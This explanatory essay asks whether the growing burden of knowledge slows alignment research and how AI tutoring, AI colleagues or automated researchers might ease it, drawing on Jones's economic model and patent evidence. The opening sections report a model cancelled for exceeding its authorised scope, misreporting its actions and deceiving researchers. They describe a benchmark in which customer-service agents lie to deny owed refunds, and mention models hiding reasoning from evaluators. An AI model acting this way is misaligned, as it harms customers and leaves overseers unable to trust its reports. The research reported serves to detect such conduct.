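# Does the burden of knowledge slow alignment research, and can AI assistance relieve it?

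## Alignment research, the burden of knowledge and three uses of AI

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. The burden of knowledge is an idea from the economics of science: as a field accumulates results, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it. Alignment research draws on many fields, so a newcomer may have to master several bodies of knowledge. AI systems can now explain unfamiliar material, write code and run experiments, which might lighten the burden.

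"Alignment" concerns what a system is trying to do. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article on the prospects for automating safety work, distinguishes it from ability and morality. A system that tries to follow its instructions but lacks the skill is still aligned, and so is one that runs a phishing campaign exactly as a scammer wants. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI and funds research on it, defines alignment more broadly, to also include avoiding harmful side effects and keeping AI systems under human oversight.

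Developers already act on the results of such work. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its planned release of the model GPT-6.1 Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's safety head, explained the decision by saying that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on keeping to its authorised scope and one on reporting the actions it took during tasks. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal account, reports that the model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI could weigh these faults before release only because somebody had built tests that reveal them.

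### An example: testing whether a model lies

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), by researchers at Notre Dame, Columbia, Georgia Tech and MIT, describes one such test, KnownLieBench. It examines whether AI systems that handle customer service for a company tell customers the truth, for example when a customer has a right to a refund but the company would rather keep the money. The researchers wrote 112 cases in eight areas, including airline refunds, security deposits, health insurance claims and debt collection, and took the rule that settles each case from a law or a retailer's official policy. The customer is in the right in 64 of the cases. The company may refuse in the other 48, which test whether a model can distinguish a justified refusal from a false one.

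Before each conversation, with no customer present, the researchers ask the model a neutral question about whether the policy entitles the customer to a refund. The case counts only if the model answers correctly, because otherwise they couldn't tell a lie from a mistake. The model then receives a private note about the company's interests. In the refund cases, the note describes heavy pressure to cut cash refunds and tells the model to avoid paying one "by any means available", but it never mentions lying. A second language model plays the customer for up to ten turns, and the tested model must finish by granting or withholding the remedy. A third model reads the transcript and quotes any false claim, and a program accepts its verdict only if the quoted words appear in one of the tested model's lines.

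The researchers ran eighteen models through the test. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied under the incentive alone, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in a little over half of the cases. The researchers then tried to train the lying out of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. They had it play through many conversations and trained it further on selected conversations in which the customer got what the company owed. On new cases, the rate of lying fell from 51% to 40%. In one new case, a customer wanted a refund to a Visa card for a charging station that had arrived without its power adapter. The original model invented a rule about customers who close their accounts, offered store credit instead, and delivered nothing. After the training, the model refunded the card and made no false claim.

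In another version of the training, the researchers selected conversations in which the third model judged that the tested model had not lied. This hardly changed how often the tested model lied under pressure. In conversations without pressure, however, the share of its lies that succeeded rose from 41% to 76%, a change that counting lies alone would not have revealed.

A project like this needs several kinds of knowledge:

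- **Machine learning** supplies the training methods, and the experience to choose between them.
- **Philosophy** supplies the distinction between a lie and an error, on which the neutral question rests. A lie is a statement that the speaker knows to be false, so a test for lying has to establish first what the speaker knows.
- **Statistics** shows how far to believe the fall from 51% to 40%. The 95% interval for the change runs from 3 to 18 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Another training method gave a fall of 5 points, with an interval that includes zero, and the researchers do not count it as an effect.
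- **Psychology** bears on the customer. The simulated one starts with high, medium or low trust, checks claims more often when trust is low, and loses trust on catching a lie. The researchers warn that this is no estimate of how real people behave.
- **Law** settles who is in the right in many of the cases.

The list omits security because the project has no security part, but anyone who meant to rely on the trained model would have to add one. Security specialists assume an opponent looking for a way round the defence. Here the opponent might be a company that words its private note differently, or it might be the model itself. Transformer raises the possibility that models which detect a test learn to show only the reasoning their evaluators would approve of.

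Other alignment projects draw on still other fields. The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI runs with governments, companies and charities, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The recipients include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules, incentives and information could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could help developers predict what kind of model training will produce.

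### The burden of knowledge

Scientists worried about how much one person can know long before anyone worked on AI. Benjamin Jones, a Northwestern economist who has studied the problem for two decades, considers a 1932 remark by Einstein its best statement. Jones (2026) quoted it in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Einstein said that knowledge had deepened enormously in every branch of science, while "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited", so each investigator would inevitably work on "a smaller and smaller section".

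Einstein's fuller passage, in *The World As I See It*, is a tribute for the seventieth birthday of Arnold Berliner, the editor of the journal *Die Naturwissenschaften*. Einstein compared the state of science to the Tower of Babel and feared that specialisation would reduce the researcher "to the level of a mechanic". He admired Berliner for countering this by persuading successful scientists to write about their work in a form that colleagues from other fields could follow well enough to form their own judgement.

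The problem grows worse with time because knowledge is harder to pass on than buildings and machines, which one generation can leave to the next by transferring ownership. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2005) points out that every person starts from nothing, learns at a limited rate and has a limited life. When there is more to learn, researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or specialise more narrowly and depend on colleagues for the rest. In a 2026 talk, Jones compared the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which the two designed by themselves, with a modern airliner, whose jet engines alone draw on some 30 disciplines at doctoral level.

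The *knowledge frontier* is the edge of what people know in an area, beyond which a contribution is new. *Depth* is how much a person must learn to reach an area's frontier. *Breadth* is the share of the relevant areas in which one person has reached the frontier. If the lying test, with security added, involves six areas, then a researcher who has reached the frontier only in machine learning has a breadth of one sixth. Because a person has limited years to study, greater depth leaves less time for breadth. If a person can learn only a fixed amount and every area becomes twice as deep, their breadth falls by half. Jones built this trade-off into a formal model of how inventors choose what to learn.

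### Three questions

Before asking whether the burden of knowledge slows alignment research and whether AI can relieve it, we need to know whether the burden exists in science at all. The essay *against the burden of knowledge* argues that a discovery can make old learning unnecessary. Once Copernicus had put the sun at the centre, the next improvement was to replace circular orbits with ellipses, which according to the essay required none of the machinery of the older Earth-centred astronomy. But Johannes Kepler, who introduced the ellipses, knew the Earth-centred system thoroughly and worked through it on the way, though his successors could leave it out. Discoveries can still make old learning unnecessary, and Jones's model allows for this by letting the depth of knowledge fall as well as rise when technology advances. Only evidence on how researchers' training, specialisation and teams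 have changed can settle whether it has fallen or risen.

Even if science in general carries a growing burden of knowledge, that burden may not be what holds alignment research back. A field can draw on many disciplines without requiring any one person to master them. For example, the intervals in the lying test come from the bootstrap, a textbook method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing data. A project that needs frontier knowledge in one area and working knowledge of five others is much easier to staff than one that needs frontier knowledge in all six. The limit may also be something other than knowledge. UK AISI holds that progress in alignment "requires a multidisciplinary effort", but its description of the barriers its grants should remove lists people, time and computing power alongside collaboration. Where computing power is the constraint, a researcher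 with broader knowledge would go no faster.

AI may remove the need for breadth, or it may only move that need to another point in the work. In the lying test, for example, training had the odd effect of making lies more effective while leaving them about as frequent. GPT-5.1 both picked the conversations for that training and graded the outcome, which the researchers list as a limitation because the training may have fitted the peculiarities of one grader. An AI system could have written all the code for that experiment, but somebody would still have needed to know how such evaluations go wrong to see that the grader's double role weakens the result. If AI does a specialist's work and only a specialist can judge whether it was done well, the project needs the specialist as much as before.

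### Three uses of AI

Which parts of the burden of knowledge AI could relieve depends on how researchers use it. An *AI research assistant* is an AI system that a person directs to read, explain, code, analyse or write. It can serve as a tutor or as a stand-in for a colleague. An *automated alignment researcher* is an AI system that works with little direction.

As a tutor and reader, AI helps a person learn. A machine-learning researcher who is planning a test for lying could ask how philosophers define a lie, have the system search and summarise the papers, and question it until the definitions are clear. Berliner's journal provided a similar service, but readers could not question its authors. AI tutoring could reduce the time needed to learn a field in depth, so a person could reach each frontier sooner, or reach more of them in the same number of years. But the learner is badly placed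 to notice errors. Jones remarked that he can chat with ChatGPT about quantum mechanics and seem to be learning something, but that its mistakes are very hard to check outside one's own expertise.

When AI substitutes for a specialist colleague, it supplies knowledge that the researcher never acquires. The same researcher might ask for the intervals around the 51% and the 40% and receive working code without learning anything about the bootstrap. This could remove the need for breadth in both the individual and the team, because the AI provides expertise that a project would otherwise recruit someone for. Jones expects research teams to shrink for this reason, other things equal, and adds that an AI teammate can work all night and needs no credit. A single conversation can move from tutoring to substitution. It counts as tutoring if the person could afterwards do the work, or judge it, without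 the AI.

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human direction. Building one has been an explicit aim since 2023, when OpenAI's now-disbanded Superalignment team set out to create a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", as quoted by Transformer. In the lying test, such an agent would think of the neutral question, write the cases, train the model and report the fall in lying. This use could increase both depth and breadth, since no human would have to reach any frontier to produce a result. People would still have to decide whether to believe the report and whether to release a model based on it.

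## How accumulating knowledge narrows researchers and enlarges teams

How the burden of knowledge acts on researchers determines which of these uses of AI could help. Jones introduces his model of this burden with the invention of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip, and the project began to lag. According to the account Jones quotes, the engineer Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who knew how to take the next step. The model explains when researchers with good ideas will increasingly need other people's expertise to carry them out, and how this affects the pace of invention.

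### The circle of knowledge

Jones pictures all knowledge as a circle with a circumference of 1. One stretch might be electronics, another biochemistry, another economics. A future innovator picks a starting point and learns everything within a distance *b* to its right, where *b* is the person's breadth. Jones assumes that depth, *D*, is the same all the way round, so the person learns an amount *b* × *D*.

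Learning has a cost, *E*:

E = (bD)^ε

The exponent ε (epsilon) sets how steeply the cost rises. Learning twice as much costs twice as much if ε is 1, and four times as much if ε is 2. Jones requires only that ε be above zero, so that learning more always costs more.

Depth depends on how far technology has advanced. Jones writes *X* for the productivity of the economy, which rises as people invent things, and assumes:

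D = X^δ

If δ (delta) is 2, a 1% rise in productivity increases the amount a newcomer must learn by about 2%. If δ is zero, inventions don't change that amount, and if δ is negative, they reduce it. Jones doesn't assume a sign for δ, so a rising burden is only one possible result of the model.

### What breadth is worth

Ideas come to innovators at random moments. Each idea needs expertise over a stretch of the circle that begins at the innovator's own starting point and has width *k*. If *k* is no larger than *b*, the innovator can carry out the idea alone. Otherwise they must find people who know the rest. The circle is a simplification because it only lets an idea join neighbouring areas, whereas the lying test joined machine learning to consumer law.

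An innovator's productivity is the average rate at which their ideas raise the productivity of the economy. Jones makes it the product of three terms:

X^χ · L^(−σ) · b^β

- **X^χ** is the effect of what people have already discovered. If χ (chi) is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier. If it is negative, they make new ones harder.
- **L^(−σ)** is the effect of crowding. *L* is the number of people in the same specialty, and σ (sigma) is above zero because people in a crowded specialty partly duplicate one another's work.
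- **b^β** is the effect of breadth. The larger β (beta) is, the more an innovator gains from knowing more areas.

Breadth helps because inventions often combine things that already exist. *Human Capital and Innovation*, a set of teaching slides by Jones (2022), describes Edison's light bulb as the old candle combined with the new electricity. Someone who knows twenty ingredients can pair them in 190 ways, compared with 45 for someone who knows ten. The model represents this advantage with β, without counting pairs. If β is 0.5, for instance, halving a person's breadth lowers their productivity by 29%.

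Broader expertise earns innovators more but also costs more to acquire, so they widen it until a little more would cost as much as it brought in. With these formulas, they always spend the same share of their lifetime earnings from ideas on learning, β/ε. (If β were larger than ε, it would pay to learn everything.) People can also take an ordinary job that needs no training, so they enter research only as long as it pays at least as well.

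### When breadth shrinks

It might seem that researchers must become narrower whenever knowledge accumulates. In the model they do so only if δ is greater than 1/ε.

Suppose productivity grows at a rate *g*. Incomes grow at the same rate, and since innovators spend a fixed share of their income on learning, that spending, *E*, also grows at *g*. The amount they learn grows at *g*/ε, while depth grows at δ*g*. Breadth is the amount learned divided by depth, so it shrinks when depth grows faster than the amount learned, which happens when δ exceeds 1/ε.

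With growth of 2% a year and an ε of 1, each year's newcomers learn 2% more than the previous year's. If δ is 0.5, depth grows by only 1% a year, so researchers become broader even though there is more to know. If δ is 1.5, depth grows by 3% a year, so breadth falls by about 1% a year and halves in roughly 70 years. In that case, researchers know a smaller part of the whole than their teachers did, even though they study more.

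The effect on teams is easiest to see if the amount a person can learn stays fixed, say at 10 units. Suppose the breadth an idea needs is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

| Depth (D) | Breadth (b) | Ideas one person can carry out alone | Average team size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 80 | 0.125 | 12.5% | 4.5 |

At a depth of 10, each person covers the whole circle, so every idea needs only one person. At a depth of 20, a person covers half the circle, so half of all ideas need one person and half need two, an average of 1.5. At a depth of 40, ideas are split evenly among those that need one, two, three and four people, an average of 2.5.

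The table assumes that researchers' ideas stay broad as their expertise narrows, which may not be true. In his 2026 talk, Jones compared research to a hallway of closed doors, where each person searches mainly near the stretch they know, and he said that people who know a smaller share of the available tools tend to have narrower ideas. An appendix to the 2005 paper allows for this and finds that teams grow only if ideas narrow more slowly than expertise. If both narrow at the same rate, team size doesn't change. At a depth of 40, for example, ideas would need at most half the circle, and the average team would still be 1.5.

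### Growth, and the difference from fishing out

How fast the economy's productivity rises depends on how many innovators there are and how productive each one is. Working through the three productivity terms, Jones arrives at a steady growth rate of:

g = (1 − σ) g_L / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

Here g_L is the growth rate of both the population and the number of innovators. It is multiplied by 1 − σ because crowding reduces what the extra people contribute. The term β(δ − 1/ε) represents the burden of knowledge, the speed at which breadth shrinks multiplied by how much breadth matters. A larger burden increases the denominator and slows growth.

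A negative χ has the same effect on growth for a different reason, which economists call *fishing out*. People have already found the best ideas, and the remaining ones are smaller or harder to find. Jones's slides describe a version by the economist Samuel Kortum, in which each new idea is a random draw from a fixed pool and is useful only if it beats the best idea so far, so improvements become rarer as the best idea gets better. Even a person who knew everything discovered so far would face this problem. Under the burden of knowledge, good ideas may be plentiful, but fewer people know enough to have them.

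The burden of knowledge and fishing out are hard to distinguish from the growth rate alone, as an invented example shows. Let the population grow by 3% a year, let σ and β both be 0.5, and let ε be 1. With a χ of 0.5 and a δ of 1, breadth stays constant and productivity grows by 3% a year. Raising δ to 3 adds a heavy burden of knowledge, and growth falls to 1%. Keeping δ at 1 and lowering χ to −0.5 adds fishing out instead, and growth also falls to 1%. But newcomers become about 2% narrower each year under the burden, while their breadth doesn't change under fishing out. This is why Jones looks for the burden in what individual researchers do. He doesn't treat the explanations as rivals, since both could apply at once.

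AI could ease the burden of knowledge by helping researchers learn faster, but faster learning would not add new ideas if few were left to find.

In the basic model, education takes money or effort but no time. Jones also presents an extended version in which innovators who learn more start their careers later. Growth can then slow even if breadth stays the same, because people spend a smaller part of their lives inventing.

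### Six predictions

The model yields three predictions about change over time:

1. Innovators get more education.
2. They become more specialised, if δ exceeds 1/ε.
3. They work in larger teams, under the same condition.

For innovators of the same generation in different fields, it yields three more:

4. Expertise is narrower where knowledge is deeper.
5. Teams are larger where knowledge is deeper.
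6. The amount of education is the same everywhere.

Oddly, people in deep fields do not study longer than people in other fields. Jones's explanation is that people choose their field partly for the income. Fewer people enter a field that is hard to learn, and the reduced crowding makes up for the difficulty. This makes incomes equal across fields, and spending on education is then equal too, because it is a fixed share of income. Innovators in deep fields therefore get less breadth from the same amount of study.

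Longer education alone is weak evidence of a burden, since in the model it comes from rising incomes and would occur even if depth never changed. It is much stronger evidence when expertise also narrows, because people who learn a smaller part of the circle should need less schooling if the frontier is no further away. Jones found evidence in patent records consistent with all six predictions, and *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) reports that scientific teams have grown while paper topics have become more concentrated.

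### When a discovery simplifies knowledge

Depth can also fall, as it did when astronomers no longer had to learn the Earth-centred system. Jones refers to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who described how a new "paradigm" replaces a field's existing framework. In the worked example, a discovery that cut depth from 40 back to 20 would return breadth to 0.5 and average team size to 1.5.

The depth of knowledge that physics required may have fallen in the early twentieth century. According to Jones, the ages at which physicists earned their doctorates and made their great discoveries fell during the quantum mechanics revolution, but not in other sciences. The Kellogg School of Management (2011) describes a related analysis of citations in important papers. Physicists of that period cited mostly recent work, which suggested to Bruce Weinberg, one of the researchers, that older scientists'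 fuller knowledge gave them no advantage. The falling ages do not prove that the required depth fell, since an exciting new field might have attracted young people for other reasons, but the citations also suggest that it did. The change did not last, and by the end of the century almost no physics laureates had earned their doctorates by the age of 25, as most laureates had at its start.

The essay *against the burden of knowledge* holds that such replacements are common and gives further examples. A new theory lowers depth only if people can stop learning the old one. Its example of the change from the geometric algebra of the Greeks to symbolic equations is a good one, since a pupil can now solve an equation without learning the Greek constructions. Its example of relativity replacing Newtonian mechanics is weaker, because physicists still learn Newton first and use his laws for most purposes.

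### If teams are costly

In the basic model, finding and working with teammates costs nothing. An innovator who lacks some expertise recruits people who have it, and the team carries out the idea at once. Narrow expertise therefore never makes anyone abandon an idea. It slows growth only because people with narrower expertise have fewer or smaller ideas.

Jones made this assumption for simplicity and says in a footnote that, without it, innovators would be unwilling to form large teams, and those with narrow expertise would abandon more of their broad ideas. Real teams take effort to coordinate and have incentive problems, such as members who leave the work to others, according to slides on the economics of collaboration from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

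Suppose these costs mean it is not worth forming teams of more than two people. At a depth of 20, no idea needs more than two people, so the limit has no effect. At a depth of 40, two people cover only half the circle, so innovators give up half of their ideas. Of the ideas they still carry out, half need one person and half need two, so the average team has 1.5 members, the same as at a depth of 20. Where these costs are high, then, stable team sizes are poor evidence that the burden is light.

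### What each use of AI would change

An AI tutor would lower the cost of learning, *E*. Depth would stay the same, but a person could learn more of it for the same money and effort. At a depth of 40, a tutor that let people learn 20 units instead of 10 would raise breadth from 0.25 to 0.5. Jones had already suggested that the rate at which one generation passes knowledge to the next could outpace the growth of knowledge, though he thought this rate probably had physiological limits. A single improvement would not be enough, because breadth would return to 0.25 if depth doubled again, to 80. To keep breadth steady, learning would have to keep getting faster, at a rate of (δ − 1/ε)*g*.

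An AI that stands in for a specialist colleague leaves *b* unchanged and supplies the other expertise an idea needs. In the worked example, a person with a breadth of 0.25 can carry out a quarter of their ideas alone. If AI can supply another 0.25, they can carry out half, and if it can supply all the rest, they can carry out every idea alone. In Jones's basic model this would do nothing for growth, because the model assumes that working with human teammates has no overhead. Real teams do have overhead, so AI could help by replacing them. When teams of more than two aren't worth forming, AI colleagues would recover the half of ideas that innovators had abandoned at a depth of 40. AI might also suggest ideas that a person with narrow knowledge would never have had, which would act like an increase in *b*. Jones points out that a model trained on all available text has far more ingredients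 to combine than any individual.

It is less clear whether teams would shrink. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models a project of fixed size, with coordination overhead, and calculates how many people would finish it soonest. The number falls from 100 without AI to 18 with the most capable AI agents it considers, because each person gets more done and produces more output that the others must integrate. In Fourie's model (*AI and the Research Team*, 2026), the laboratory takes on more work as AI makes it cheaper, so teams grow at first and start to shrink only once AI does most of what the members used to do. If AI could in principle do all of that work, Fourie's median estimate is that teams would start to shrink once it did 91% of it. Fourie found no detectable effect on team size in data through 2025, which is unsurprising because researchers' use of coding agents surged only at the end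 of that year. Teams exist in both models because there is a lot of work to do, whereas in Jones's model they exist because no member knows enough alone. AI could therefore shrink a team by taking over its routine work without reducing the burden of knowledge.

Automated alignment researchers would change the number of innovators, *L*, and the breadth of each, *b*. A developer can train one AI system and run many copies, so new researchers would not each have to be trained to the frontier, as people do. The number of researchers could then grow with the supply of computing power instead of the population, and in the formula growth is proportional to g_L. If the systems have reached the frontier in every area, their *b* is 1. However, copies of one system may pursue the same ideas, which would make crowding (σ) worse. If good ideas are running out (χ below zero), automated researchers will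 also face the same shortage as people.

None of these quantities measures how well anyone can judge an idea. In the model, an idea works once a team has the expertise to carry it out. Jones has since modelled research as a set of tasks in which a slow one can hold up the rest. He had already noted in 2005 that broader innovators may be better at telling which of their ideas are feasible and valuable, but he left this out of the formulas. The ability to judge ideas matters a lot once AI supplies the expertise, because a researcher with a breadth of 0.25 may then have to judge work from the other three quarters of the circle.

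## What patents, papers and careers show

Patents name their inventors, so Jones could follow individuals from one invention to the next and test whether careers change as his model predicts. He used the 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999. Patents don't give inventors' ages, so he had a program look up 224,152 inventors by name and postcode on AnyBirthday.com, a website that drew on public records. It found a unique match for 56,281 of them, about a quarter. These inventors are not a random sample, but they show the same trends in teams and specialisation as the full data.

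### Inventors from 1975 to 1999

| What Jones measured | Sample | Trend | Across 36 technology categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | All patents, 1975–1999 | Up from 1.70 to 2.25 | Rising in all 36 |
| Age at first patent | Inventors aged 25–35, after 1985 | Up by over half a year per decade | Rising in 29 |
| Chance that the next patent is in another field | Solo inventors who patented again within three years, 1975–1993 | Down 6% per decade | Falling in 34 |
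| Time between patents | Inventors who patented again within three years, 1975–1993 | No clear trend | Significant fall in 19, significant rise in 11 |

Jones's headline figure for team growth, 17% a decade, is for American teams. Foreign teams grew more slowly, and team size across all patents rose about 12% a decade.

Age at first patent was harder to measure. The name records start in 1975, so an inventor who first appears in 1976 at the age of 50 may have held patents for decades. Jones therefore counted only people who first appeared after 1985, when they were between 25 and 35. Their average age rose by 0.66 years per decade, or less than a year over the whole period. Part of this rise may come from the baby boom. Americans born in the largest birth years, around 1960, were in their mid-twenties in 1985 and their mid-thirties in 1995, which would raise the group's average age even if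 nobody started later.

He measured specialisation by how often an inventor's next patent fell in a different one of the patent office's 414 classes, since someone with narrow expertise should find it harder to switch. He left out people who invent in teams, because a chemist can do the same chemistry for teams in different industries. Among solo inventors, the chance of switching fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year. However, solo inventors became less typical as teams spread, so some of the fall may come from changes in who still worked alone.

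When Jones published the study in 2009, he reported the same three trends. He was slightly more cautious about differences between fields, describing "little variation" in age where the 2005 version had found none.

### Shallow and deep fields

The patent records also fit the model's prediction that people in deep fields specialise more and form larger teams but do not study longer. In 30 of the 36 categories, inventors got their first patent at an average age of about 29, whether they worked on X-ray equipment or furniture. Limiting the sample to ages 25 to 35 would compress any differences between categories, but Jones got the same result with other age ranges. Team size varied much more, from an average of 1.41 inventors for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs.

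To measure depth of knowledge directly, Jones counted the patents each patent cites, the patents those cite, and so on. The size of this citation tree roughly indicates how much knowledge an invention builds on. Patents with larger trees had larger teams. Among patents with the largest trees, one more standard deviation in tree size went with about one more inventor. Larger teams cited slightly fewer patents directly, so their larger trees weren't simply the result of citing more. Age at first patent rose by at most 0.1 years (about five weeks) per standard deviation in tree size.

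Solo inventors in areas with large trees were also less likely to switch fields. Jones gives this result less weight, because a large tree may mean an area has recently been easy to invent in, and people stay where things are going well. The same doubt applies to team size, since a company may put more people on a technology that is succeeding. Depth and teamwork are correlated in these comparisons, but other differences between drugs and amusement devices might also matter.

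### Other reasons why teams might grow

Teams have grown on papers as well as patents. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi calculated in 2007 that the average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, list three explanations that researchers have offered for this growth: specialisation, better communication, and problems that need several disciplines. Specialisation and multidisciplinary problems are close to the burden of knowledge, but better communication is a rival explanation. If telephones, cheap flights and email made it easier to work together, teams would grow even if nobody needed a colleague's knowledge more than before.

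If cheaper communication explains the growth in team size, collaboration should have grown mainly between people who work far apart. Chen, Qiao and Zhang (2025), in *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration*, studied nearly 500,000 economics publications and working papers written since 1886. The number of authors per paper rose, but collaboration between institutions declined in the twentieth century and increased only in the twenty-first. For much of the period, then, economists were increasingly writing with colleagues at their own institutions, whom they could already talk to easily. Better communication may explain some of the recent growth, but it explains the earlier growth poorly.

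Rules about credit could also add names to papers. If universities count publications, two colleagues who put each other's names on their papers both look twice as productive. A technician who would once have been thanked in the acknowledgments may now be listed as an author. This is less likely with patents, because listing the wrong inventors can invalidate a patent under US law. Jones also found that teams grew among all seven types of patent owner, including companies and governments, which do not have universities' promotion rules or depend on the same grants.

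Team growth doesn't by itself measure the burden of knowledge, since projects may have become larger without requiring more kinds of expertise. Chen and colleagues found that larger teams have written a growing proportion of highly cited papers, which would make sense if combining expertise has become more useful. But the proportion would also grow if there were more large teams, and a paper with more authors has more people to tell others about it, which could raise its citations. Citations also don't measure everything that matters. In Wu and colleagues' analysis of more than 65 million papers, patents and other works, small teams were more likely to disrupt a field, while large ones tended to develop existing ideas.

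### Longer training

University training for researchers has also lengthened. Between 1967 and 1986, the age at which Americans finished a doctorate rose in all major fields, and Jones cites a National Research Council report that attributed the rise to students spending longer in the doctoral programme itself. In the life sciences, doctorates have taken longer since the 1960s and postdoctoral posts have become more common. Over the twentieth century, the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their best-known work rose by six years.

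Training seems to explain why great innovators started their careers later. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) found that this delay closely followed the age at which they received their doctorates. An ageing population might explain why more discoveries came from older scientists, but it would not make young scientists start later.

But training can lengthen even if the amount to learn hasn't grown. A laboratory head has reasons to keep a skilled and inexpensive doctoral student for another year, and a graduate who can't find a permanent post may take a second temporary one. Jones's answer, that expertise has narrowed at the same time, is a good argument against explanations that cover only the length of training. It is weaker against those that also cover the narrowing, such as fierce competition for jobs, which could both keep people in training for longer and push them to stay on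 the safe topic they already know.

### The cost of changing field

If reaching a frontier takes years, researchers who leave their own area should do worse work, at least for a while. Jones and several colleagues, led by Hill, tested this in a 2025 *Nature* paper and called the loss of impact the *pivot penalty*.

Their measure of distance compares the journals a new paper cites with those its authors cited before. It is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, a standard way of comparing proportions. Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cited machine-learning journals 80 times and statistics journals 60 times. A new paper that cites both in the same ratio has a distance of 0. One that cites only machine-learning journals has a distance of 0.2, because the similarity is 80 divided by √(80² + 60²), or 0.8. One that cites only law journals has a distance of 1.

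The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less likely they were to produce a high-impact paper. In his 2026 talk, Jones showed that this decline was already present in the 1970s, steeper in the 1990s and steeper again in the 2010s. The same was true of patents. He interprets the steepening as quantitative support for Einstein's point that each researcher is increasingly stuck in a narrow area.

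The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a commissioned review of an earlier version, praises the data and raises other possible explanations for the penalty. Rewards for a distant move may come later, so an early count of citations would understate them. Journals may also have come to favour specialised work, which would increase the penalty even if moving had become no harder. The reviewer also questions measuring moves by journal instead of by field. Two journals in the same subject count as completely different, so a researcher can seem to have moved far without having done so. The matching result for patents answers the point about journals' preferences fairly well, since no journal decides which patents other inventors cite.

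People who move may also differ from people who stay. A researcher whose work is going badly has more reason to leave, and might have done badly anywhere. Hill and colleagues addressed this by studying moves prompted by outside events, such as the turn to COVID-19 research in 2020, and found a penalty there too. This supports the view that moving caused the penalty in those cases. Several things could have caused the penalty's growth since the 1970s.

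*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares periods in which the same biomedical researcher was more and less specialised, which removes the effect of any talent that stays constant. An increase in specialisation of one standard deviation went with about 26% more citations per paper. The gain was smaller for experienced researchers and for those who published a lot, but specialising never hurt at any career stage in the data. The comparison can't rule out that a run of good results both kept a person in one area and attracted citations.

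### Penalties before a career begins

An established researcher who changes fields loses name recognition and contacts to ask for advice or data, as well as knowledge. Applicants to doctoral programmes have little reputation or network to lose, so studying them helps distinguish the effects of these losses from those of a lack of training.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) shows that applicants who try to change discipline face a penalty in admissions. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of it. Most of the penalty may come from doubt about outsiders, since a letter doesn't add to what an applicant knows. But applicants who have such a letter have probably worked with its author, and may have learned the subject that way.

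Once admitted, outsiders were less likely than other students to graduate and no more likely to achieve exceptional publications or citations. If committees had merely been prejudiced against outsiders, those they admitted should have been unusually strong and done at least as well as other students. Departments may have supported them less well, but the results fit a real shortage of preparation better than they fit prejudice alone.

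### Physicists who switch more often

Some findings seem to contradict the idea that researchers are confined to ever smaller areas. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals. The study linked any two of a physicist's papers that shared a reference and treated the resulting clusters as research topics. Most of the physicists had three or four main topics.

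They then compared generations over the same length of career. Physicists who started in the 1970s had about as many topics as those who started in the 1940s, but switched between them more often from one paper to the next. The later group tended to work on several topics almost at once, rather than finish with one before taking up another as the earlier group had. The increase in switching disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's papers, so it wasn't simply a result of physicists publishing more.

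Physicists can switch topics more often without becoming broader, because breadth is the share of relevant areas a researcher covers, and physics has grown. If it had 100 topics when one physicist started and 200 when another did, and each worked on four, breadth would have fallen from 4% to 2%. Teamwork could also let a specialist apply one skill to several topics, although Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding papers for which a physicist deserved little of the credit. Their results do count against the strongest version of Jones's claim, that researchers cannot leave the area they know, because these physicists often moved between topics, though within a set that stayed about the same size.

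In roughly the first 12 years of their careers, the most productive physicists switched less than others, and later they switched more. This fits the idea that a researcher first has to reach the frontier of one field and can then branch out from it. However, physicists with the most citations per paper switched less at every stage. Zeng and colleagues suggest that frequent switchers look less like leaders in any one field. If so, part of the pivot penalty may reflect reputation rather than the quality of the work.

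### The release of Soviet mathematics

It is hard to isolate the cause of a trend over decades because everything else changes too. Ideally, an economist would advance the knowledge frontier in some fields but not in others, and watch what researchers did. The collapse of the Soviet Union came close to this. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from the West and were much stronger in some subfields than in others. After 1990, Western mathematicians in the subfields where the Soviets were strong suddenly had a large body of unfamiliar results to learn, while those in the other subfields had little that was new.

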